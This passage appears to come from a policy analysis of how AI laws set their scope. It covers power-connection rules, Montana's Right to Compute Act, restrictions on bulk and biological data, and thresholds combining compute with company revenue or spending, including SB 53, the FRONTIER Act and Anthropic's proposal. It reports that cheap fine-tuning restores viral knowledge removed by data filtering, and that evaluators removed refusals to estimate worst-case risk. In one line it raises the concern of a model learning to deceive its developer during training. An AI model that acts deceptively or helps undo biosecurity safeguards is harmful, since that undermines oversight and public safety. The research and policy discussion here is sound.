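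Some developers may avoid the grid by generating their own power. SB 6's connection standards would not apply to a site that doesn't request a connection, which is reasonable for a law about the grid. New York's bill also covers sites that take gas or water from a utility, so a developer would need independent supplies of those too to avoid it. The federal bill covers a site's power capacity whatever the source, as it should if the aim is to limit AI.

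### Montana's right to compute

Montana has used the same drafting method to protect computing from regulation. The governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Act, the state and its local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this is strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to a law, and that the government has the burden of proof.

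The Act defines computational resources as any tools or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that facilitate any form of computation or data processing. The definition sets no numerical threshold and seems to cover a slide rule as well as a data centre. Such breadth would be absurd in a law that imposed duties, but it does little harm in one that grants a right, because it only extends the right to simple tools that nobody is trying to restrict.

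Under the Act, a Montana county would find it difficult to defend a moratorium like Maine's. Preventing nuisances from data centres counts as a compelling interest, so the county could probably act against a noisy site. A ban on every site above 20 megawatts would also stop quiet ones, so it would be hard to call narrowly tailored. Higher electricity bills are not on the Act's list of compelling interests, though the list is not exhaustive. The Act does not affect federal law, so it could not block the Sanders bill. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the Act.

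Even Montana's law has to define AI, because it also regulates some uses of it. Anyone who uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control critical infrastructure must adopt a risk management policy. The final printed text shows that legislators replaced an earlier requirement for "shutdown capabilities" with this milder one. The law's definition of an AI system has nearly the same wording as the EU's but covers only systems based on machine learning, so it leaves out the expert systems that the European Commission includes.

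Under Montana's Act, a system is "critical" if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. Colorado's 2024 law used similar terms, but Montana's Act does not define "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether software that opens a dam's gates makes one. The Act excludes calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other familiar software, much as Colorado's new law does.

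Montana's legislators could not have replaced this definition with a limit on megawatts or computing operations. A program that controls a dam may run on a single small computer, and the danger comes from what it controls.

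## Rules triggered by data

Data is the least physical input to AI. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so an inspector who finds one cannot tell how many others exist. A customs officer can stop a crate of chips and a utility can refuse to connect a building, but nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Laws about data therefore mostly regulate the people who hold it, when they sell it, publish it or train a model on it.

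Existing rules and proposals lower a compute threshold for models trained on a sensitive kind of data, restrict the data itself, or make developers disclose what data they used.

### A lower threshold for biological models

President Biden's order generally required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations, according to the text in the Federal Register. Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins.

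The order doesn't explain the lower figure, but the likely reason is that specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, has versions with 40 billion and 7 billion parameters. The usual approximation gives:

larger version: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

smaller version: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23

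The larger version is about 45 times below the general threshold, so only the biological threshold would have covered it. The smaller version is almost exactly at the biological threshold, so whether it was covered would have depended on how its developer counted.

The order did not define "primarily". Suppose a data set contains 1 trillion letters of DNA, each treated as one token, and 500 billion tokens of English. It is two-thirds biological if measured in tokens but one-third biological if measured in characters, because an English token is about four characters long.

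The word also created a loophole. A company could have trained a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and used 5 × 10^23 of them on DNA. The DNA training would have been five times the biological threshold but only 1 per cent of the total, so neither threshold would have applied. A developer of a purely biological model near the threshold could also have added enough ordinary text, at little cost, to make biology a minority of the training.

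The biological threshold disappeared with the order, and the states that adopted the general figure left it out.

### Counting people instead of operations

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts the data itself. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. It limits deals that would give bulk data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba, or to people and companies connected with them. Data counts as "bulk" above these thresholds:

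| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name and a phone's device number | More than 100,000 people |
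| A mixture of these | The lowest threshold for any kind in the mixture |

The count covers the previous 12 months and adds together deals between the same two parties. Anonymised and encrypted data count too, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by removing names.

The Department of Justice gives AI as one reason foreign access to this data has become more dangerous. But the rule doesn't define AI, because it applies whether or not AI is involved. A hospital that sold 150 patients' genomes to a Chinese company would break the rule whether the buyer wanted to train a model on them or just store them. The rule can also apply to a finished model. In one of its examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to it, including to customers whose access to such data the rule restricts. If the company should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records, selling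 those customers access is a prohibited transfer of data.

Many genetic studies include thousands of people, but several provisions reduce the risk that the limit of 100 genomes will catch ordinary medical research. The rule covers only data brokerage and agreements with vendors, employees or investors. An American institution that does research in its own laboratory in China is outside the rule if it makes no such deal. The rule also exempts work under federal grants and some clinical trials and drug approvals.

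Researchers still have to work out whether they qualify, and universities such as the University of Colorado's medical campus have published guidance (CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*). In one of the rule's examples, a genomics clinic stores encrypted research data with an American cloud company, which hires technicians in one of the listed countries. The rule prohibits the company from hiring them if they can access the files, even in encrypted form.

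The rule's main loophole is that it counts each seller's deals separately. If twenty unconnected clinics each sold 90 genomes to the same Chinese buyer, the buyer would have 1,800 and no clinic would have passed the threshold. The rule prohibits deals meant to evade it, but that wouldn't cover a clinic that knew nothing of the other nineteen. The rule also excludes data that is already lawfully public, which is sensible because restricting one more copy would achieve little.

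### What a model loses without the data

A different approach is to keep dangerous data out of training. This helps only if a model that has never seen the data also lacks the dangerous ability, and researchers have tested that in biological and general-purpose models.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test measured how closely the models' rankings of mutations by their effects on proteins matched laboratory results, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. Leaving out viral proteins lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements but barely changed it across 186 non-viral sets. The loss was smaller in the 650-million-parameter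 model and not statistically significant in the three smallest. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had left out, which restored the lost performance. The most expensive case took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or about $80 of computing. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on 315 billion tokens had taken about 5.7 × 10^21, so the repair needed less than half a per cent as much. (Even the original training was far below Biden's biological threshold.)

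The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including fungi, plants and people) out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training restored some of the missing ability at low cost. This training worked well for viruses closely related to those in the added data and much less well for distant relatives. The original model also already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses, so leaving out the data had not fully removed the ability.

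The results are more encouraging for general language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or about 8 per cent of documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to such threats, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could.

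That is a large improvement, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could undo the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. The company reduced the biology-related data in gpt-oss's training but did not make the same reduction for another of its models, o4-mini. After training both models not to refuse requests, it found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because reducing the data is a weaker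 measure than removing it.

A law requiring developers to leave dangerous data out of training would slow down people who lack that data but hardly hinder anyone who has it. This is a good argument for also controlling access to the data.

### Grading biological data by risk

In February 2026 Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed such controls in the journal Science. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea. A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

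| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
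| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would bring their software to the data in a secure computing environment and take away only results that somebody had checked.

The levels also cover data other than sequences, the only kind that Biden's biological threshold mentioned. Bloomfield and colleagues worry most about laboratory measurements of what a virus does. These measurements take expertise and money to produce, so controlling them at the source could be more effective than controlling the computers that process them.

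Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write precise rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The proposal criticizes American research policy for too often making scientists judge what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, but it defines its own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn. Until the board replaces that phrase with lists of virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data, the proposal will have the same drafting problem as a statute that defines AI. The lists would also remove the need to define an AI system.

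The proposal covers only newly created data. This avoids a hopeless attempt to remove existing files from the internet, but leaves the most obvious loophole, which is that people can still use those files. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that scientists shouldn't post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Maiwald and colleagues repaired their models with viral proteins from a public database, and the proposal would not restrict access to those proteins.

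It could also slow medicine, since vaccine designers need much of the same data as people who want to make a virus worse. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study requested by Biden's order, notes that the most competitive models learn from enormous volumes of general data. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. That should help once an outbreak is obvious, but fast sharing is also valuable in the first weeks, when officials may not yet know that the outbreak is significant. The exception should therefore take effect on early suspicion, before any formal declaration.

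### Disclosing what went into a model

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system to publish documentation about the system's training data, but does not restrict the data itself. Under Public.law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the documentation must include a high-level summary of the data sets and state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to Californians, even free of charge. In *California's AB 2013*, Tene interprets "data" broadly, as any item used in training.

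AB 2013 imposes duties concerning data, but its scope depends on a definition of generative AI, so it is not really an input rule. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines generative AI as a kind of artificial intelligence, which it defines using the verb "infer", as SB 53 and the EU AI Act do. The verb causes little trouble here because a system must also generate content resembling its training data, which excludes scoring tools. But the law has no minimum size, so a student who fine-tuned a published chatbot and put it online would apparently have to document the data.

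The EU AI Act places a similar requirement on developers of general-purpose AI models, so the requirement's scope depends on what counts as such a model. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers public data sets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and material collected from websites. Developers must list the top 10 per cent of website domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer.

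These summaries may help a publisher find out whether a developer used its work. They are less useful for finding dangerous data, because a small collection of virus measurements could come from a website far below the top 10 per cent. A regulator worried about such data would have to ask for it specifically.

### Synthetic data and durability

Synthetic data weakens most of these rules. A hospital could train a model on thousands of real genomes, use it to generate artificial ones with the same statistical patterns, and sell those to a foreign developer. The artificial genomes would not describe actual Americans, so they would probably fall outside the Justice Department's count. The department could still object if the model had copied real people's records or if the hospital had meant to evade the rule. The biosecurity proposal covers one version of this problem by including protein structures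 that software predicts from viral sequences. As with distillation, regulators who write a rule about original data have to specify whether it also covers what a model produces from that data.

Thresholds based on the number of people should stay useful longer than thresholds based on the number of computing operations, because better chips and algorithms do not change how many Americans a data set describes. They may, however, let a buyer learn more from the same data. If 90 genomes become far more revealing in ten years, the government can lower the threshold, but it cannot recover the genomes that clinics have already sold.

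The biosecurity levels depend more on how the science develops. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, but acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, level 1 sequences will need stricter controls, though a great many are already public.

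## Bills that combine computing power with company size

A law can also regulate the company that pays for a model's chips, electricity and data. An entity-based rule covers a company because of its size or spending, whatever model it builds. Companies already keep accounts, so a regulator can tell which ones the rule covers before the next training run starts, and a better algorithm doesn't change a company's revenue from the previous year. Most American legislators who have tried this have kept a compute threshold and added a financial test.

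### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. The paper begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than other models at mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at both, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

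They also argue that a law considering each model separately would miss some dangers. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A company might also own a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together.

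An entity-based law also wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a duty to report on each new one is likely to cause arguments about when a changed model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any important new abilities it has found in any of its models. The company would also report major decisions between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

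They compare AI companies to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so much of the law applies to the bank itself. Drugs are approved one by one, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later. The bank comparison fits a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers and changes every few weeks. It fits less well once a company has published a model for anyone to download, because good management can no longer do much about the downloaded copies.

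### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for such a law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say legislators could choose another figure, or count only spending on computing power.

The sample still has to define the research that counts. It refers to training advanced models on large and varied data sets so that they can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Schuett criticised definitions of AI for this comparison with human intelligence. The wording would rarely matter for a company that only builds chatbots, but it could determine whether a more varied business is covered. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, with $900 million going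 to general models and $600 million to choosing advertisements. Only the $900 million counts, which puts the company below the trigger, and its own accountants decide which researchers belong to which project.

A company might also divide its spending between two subsidiaries, giving each $900 million so that neither reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example by treating companies under common control as one in banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less convincing for two independent companies that share the cost of one model, since neither controls the other.

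A small company with a strong model is a harder problem. A company that mostly copied published methods, and trained its model as cheaply as DeepSeek trained V3, could keep its spending far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based law might not be an adequate response if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, though they think it would still be necessary. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone such a law would not cover.

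### California's revenue test

SB 53 imposes more requirements on larger frontier developers. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and must publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of its internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries could become routine paperwork, since a company has to file one even when nothing has changed.

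Three imaginary developers show how the two tests interact:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used for its largest model | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Revenue per year, all from AI | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Spending on AI development per year | $3 billion | $400 million | $15 billion |

Cedar passes both thresholds, so it has every duty. Birch passes only the compute threshold, so it must publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. Alder has no duties as a frontier developer, although it has a hundred times Birch's revenue and may have a better model.

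The revenue test therefore cannot bring in a company that the compute threshold has missed. It only spares some companies above the threshold, which is a sensible way to protect small companies but does nothing about efficient models. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26. A company that kept all its models below that level would, like Alder, not be covered, however much it earned.

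Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Having few paying customers doesn't make Birch's model safer, and a company with little income may have less to spend on security. The better argument for the revenue test is that small companies are least able to afford the paperwork.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At the prices in Clark's estimate, Alder's largest model cost about $42 million to train and Birch's about $139 million, so all three companies would be covered. Many others would be too, because a $5 million training run would use less compute than even the EU's threshold.

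### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation says the draft's compute threshold matches the one in the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company must have revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer at all under the draft. The state laws set no minimum revenue for that category. The Forum adds that the draft's definition of a large frontier developer mostly matches the states'.

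If the $50 million federal minimum is a yearly figure, Birch would have no duties as a frontier developer under the draft. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call, so Birch might no longer have the basic duties it has in California.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps 10^26 operations but changes the money tests. It sorts frontier developers by their totals over the previous three years:

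| Class | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessments by a licensed outside organisation |

These are three-year totals, so the lower class begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. If Birch's figures have been steady, it has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years, so it is "large" and must publish a framework. The same company may therefore be exempt under the June draft, but have basic duties in California and much heavier ones under the July bill.

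A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion a year but had no revenue would not be "large", however big its training runs. Such a company might use its best model only for its own research, which is one of the situations that worry people most. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover this company because it is based only on spending.

The bill handles accounting better, because it counts money spent on AI development whether a company records it as an immediate expense or as an investment. A developer therefore could not reduce its total by reclassifying a purchase of chips. But the bill uses the usual federal definition of "AI", which is broad enough to cover Microsoft Word's autocorrect. That breadth does no harm in the definition of a frontier model, because the threshold of 10^26 operations excludes programs like autocorrect. It could matter in the spending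 test, since a retailer that trained one very large model would also have to count everything it spent on software that recommends products.

The bill also combines a developer's figures with those of its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate is badly drafted. The definition refers to one company controlling another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a subsidiary of a subsidiary but excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably reject this reading, and adding "directly or" would remove the doubt.

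Under the FRONTIER Act, no official could designate a model below the compute threshold, a power the European Commission has. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule as technology evolves, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise them.

This restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold where it best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, accounting for more efficient algorithms. If tests showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations gave real help with biological weapons, the instructions would call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set one. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure companies that the law would not expand to cover more of them, and expected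 the frontier to move only upwards.

Adding a company-size test doesn't solve this problem either, because a developer's published framework has to cover only its frontier models. If Cedar, a "very large" developer, also released an efficient model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a frontier model, Cedar could leave that model out of its framework.

Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may change. By early December it was one of three main proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

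Powers like these make errors of scope more serious. The developer of a harmless model that falls under SB 53 has to do some paperwork, but under a rule of prior approval it would have to wait for permission to release the model. Evaluators inside a company, however, could examine all of its models, including those below any compute threshold, if the law let them. That would be close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

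### The dispute over 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold combined with a money test. A developer would be covered under this condition:

more than 10^25 operations AND (AI revenue above $500 million a year OR AI research spending above $1 billion a year)

Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* mentions financial cutoffs without a computing-power test: about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Exempting companies below the cutoffs is meant to spare startups.

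The table applies each rule to the three developers, assuming that their figures have been steady for three years.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | All duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Probably not covered | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered | "Large" | "Very large" |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
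| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Michigan's bill | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic's version covers Alder, the case that the laws and bills based on 10^26 operations miss. It does not cover Birch, although Birch used more than three times as many operations as Alder.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the proposed threshold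 of 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

The hundredfold figure is correct, since 10^27 divided by 10^25 is 100, but it is based on the very largest training runs. The models McCandlish described took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the gap for them is less than tenfold.

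Sacks would have a strong case against a threshold of 10^25 operations alone. At Clark's prices, that much computing costs about $6.9 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price should keep falling. But neither account of his objection mentions the money test. Under that test, the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and few people would call such a company small.

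MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, made the proposal sound broader than it is by presenting the three figures as separate ways of being covered. Under that reading, the rules would apply to every startup with a model above 10^25 and to any company with $500 million in AI revenue, even one that had never trained a large model. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, states the test correctly and counts only five companies that meet it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That list may be too short, since Microsoft and Amazon also build models and spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI, but the proposal would still cover only a small number of companies.

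Huxiu, like Sacks, suspects that companies already at the frontier would benefit. It argues that they have the staff and procedures to comply, while a newcomer would have to pay for all of them once it crossed the threshold. That is a fair objection to almost any rule with a size threshold, though the newcomer would by then be earning or spending a great deal.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks directly about startups, but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, did respond to critics of the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino described the draft as translating the June framework into legislative language, so it presumably keeps the money test. He also discussed "risk thresholds", but he meant the number of deaths or amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe, not the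 number of computing operations.

Most of the criticism he was answering came from the other side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim and Sacks could both be right, because a bill can cover many companies and still have little effect on them.

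Sacks's word "eventually" matters more than his arithmetic, because 10^25 operations will exclude fewer and fewer companies as computing gets cheaper. Unless somebody raises that figure, whether a company is covered will depend almost entirely on the money test. The framework would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review all the criteria at least once a year. Many established software companies now sell AI features, and the framework does not specify how much of a subscription counts as "AI-derived" when an assistant is one feature among dozens.

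The framework is also unclear about companies that adapt other companies' models. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue might, for example, fine-tune Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If this counts as developing a model that required more than 10^25 operations, Sacks's prediction becomes much more plausible for medium-sized companies, though still not for startups. The framework could resolve this in one sentence by adopting the European Commission's rule, which counts a modification only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

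### A definition based on capability

The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The Great American AI Act draft would help by giving CAISI a basis in statute and a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

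Such a definition would treat Alder and Cedar alike if their models were equally dangerous. It would also cover a capable model made by distillation or by pruning (deleting the less useful parts of a larger model). Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, CAISI could widen the category as well as narrow it.

The Center also wants the category to stay limited to relatively few models. A category based on risk can stay that small only while few models are dangerous. If a hundred developers could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, CAISI would have to either cover many more models or leave out some dangerous ones.

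Timing is a more basic difficulty, because nobody can fully measure a model's capabilities until its training ends. Suppose a developer trains a model from January to May and tests it in June. If the law applies only once the tests show a dangerous ability, it would not cover the theft of the model in April or the developer's own use of it in May. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving the developer, is likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

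A compute threshold and a money test avoid this because a developer knows its budget in advance. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need fewer operations and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, but it would start with operations and money. Legislators could also use compute and money to decide which companies must test their models, then use the test results to decide which companies have further duties. That would remove the incentive to avoid testing, at least for companies above the compute and money thresholds.

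A law could also apply test results to the company instead of the model. If a developer's last model had dangerous abilities, the developer would have to protect and monitor the next one from the first day of training, however few operations it planned to use. This would work well for Alder, which releases one efficient model after another, but not for a newcomer's first model, because nobody would test it until it was finished.
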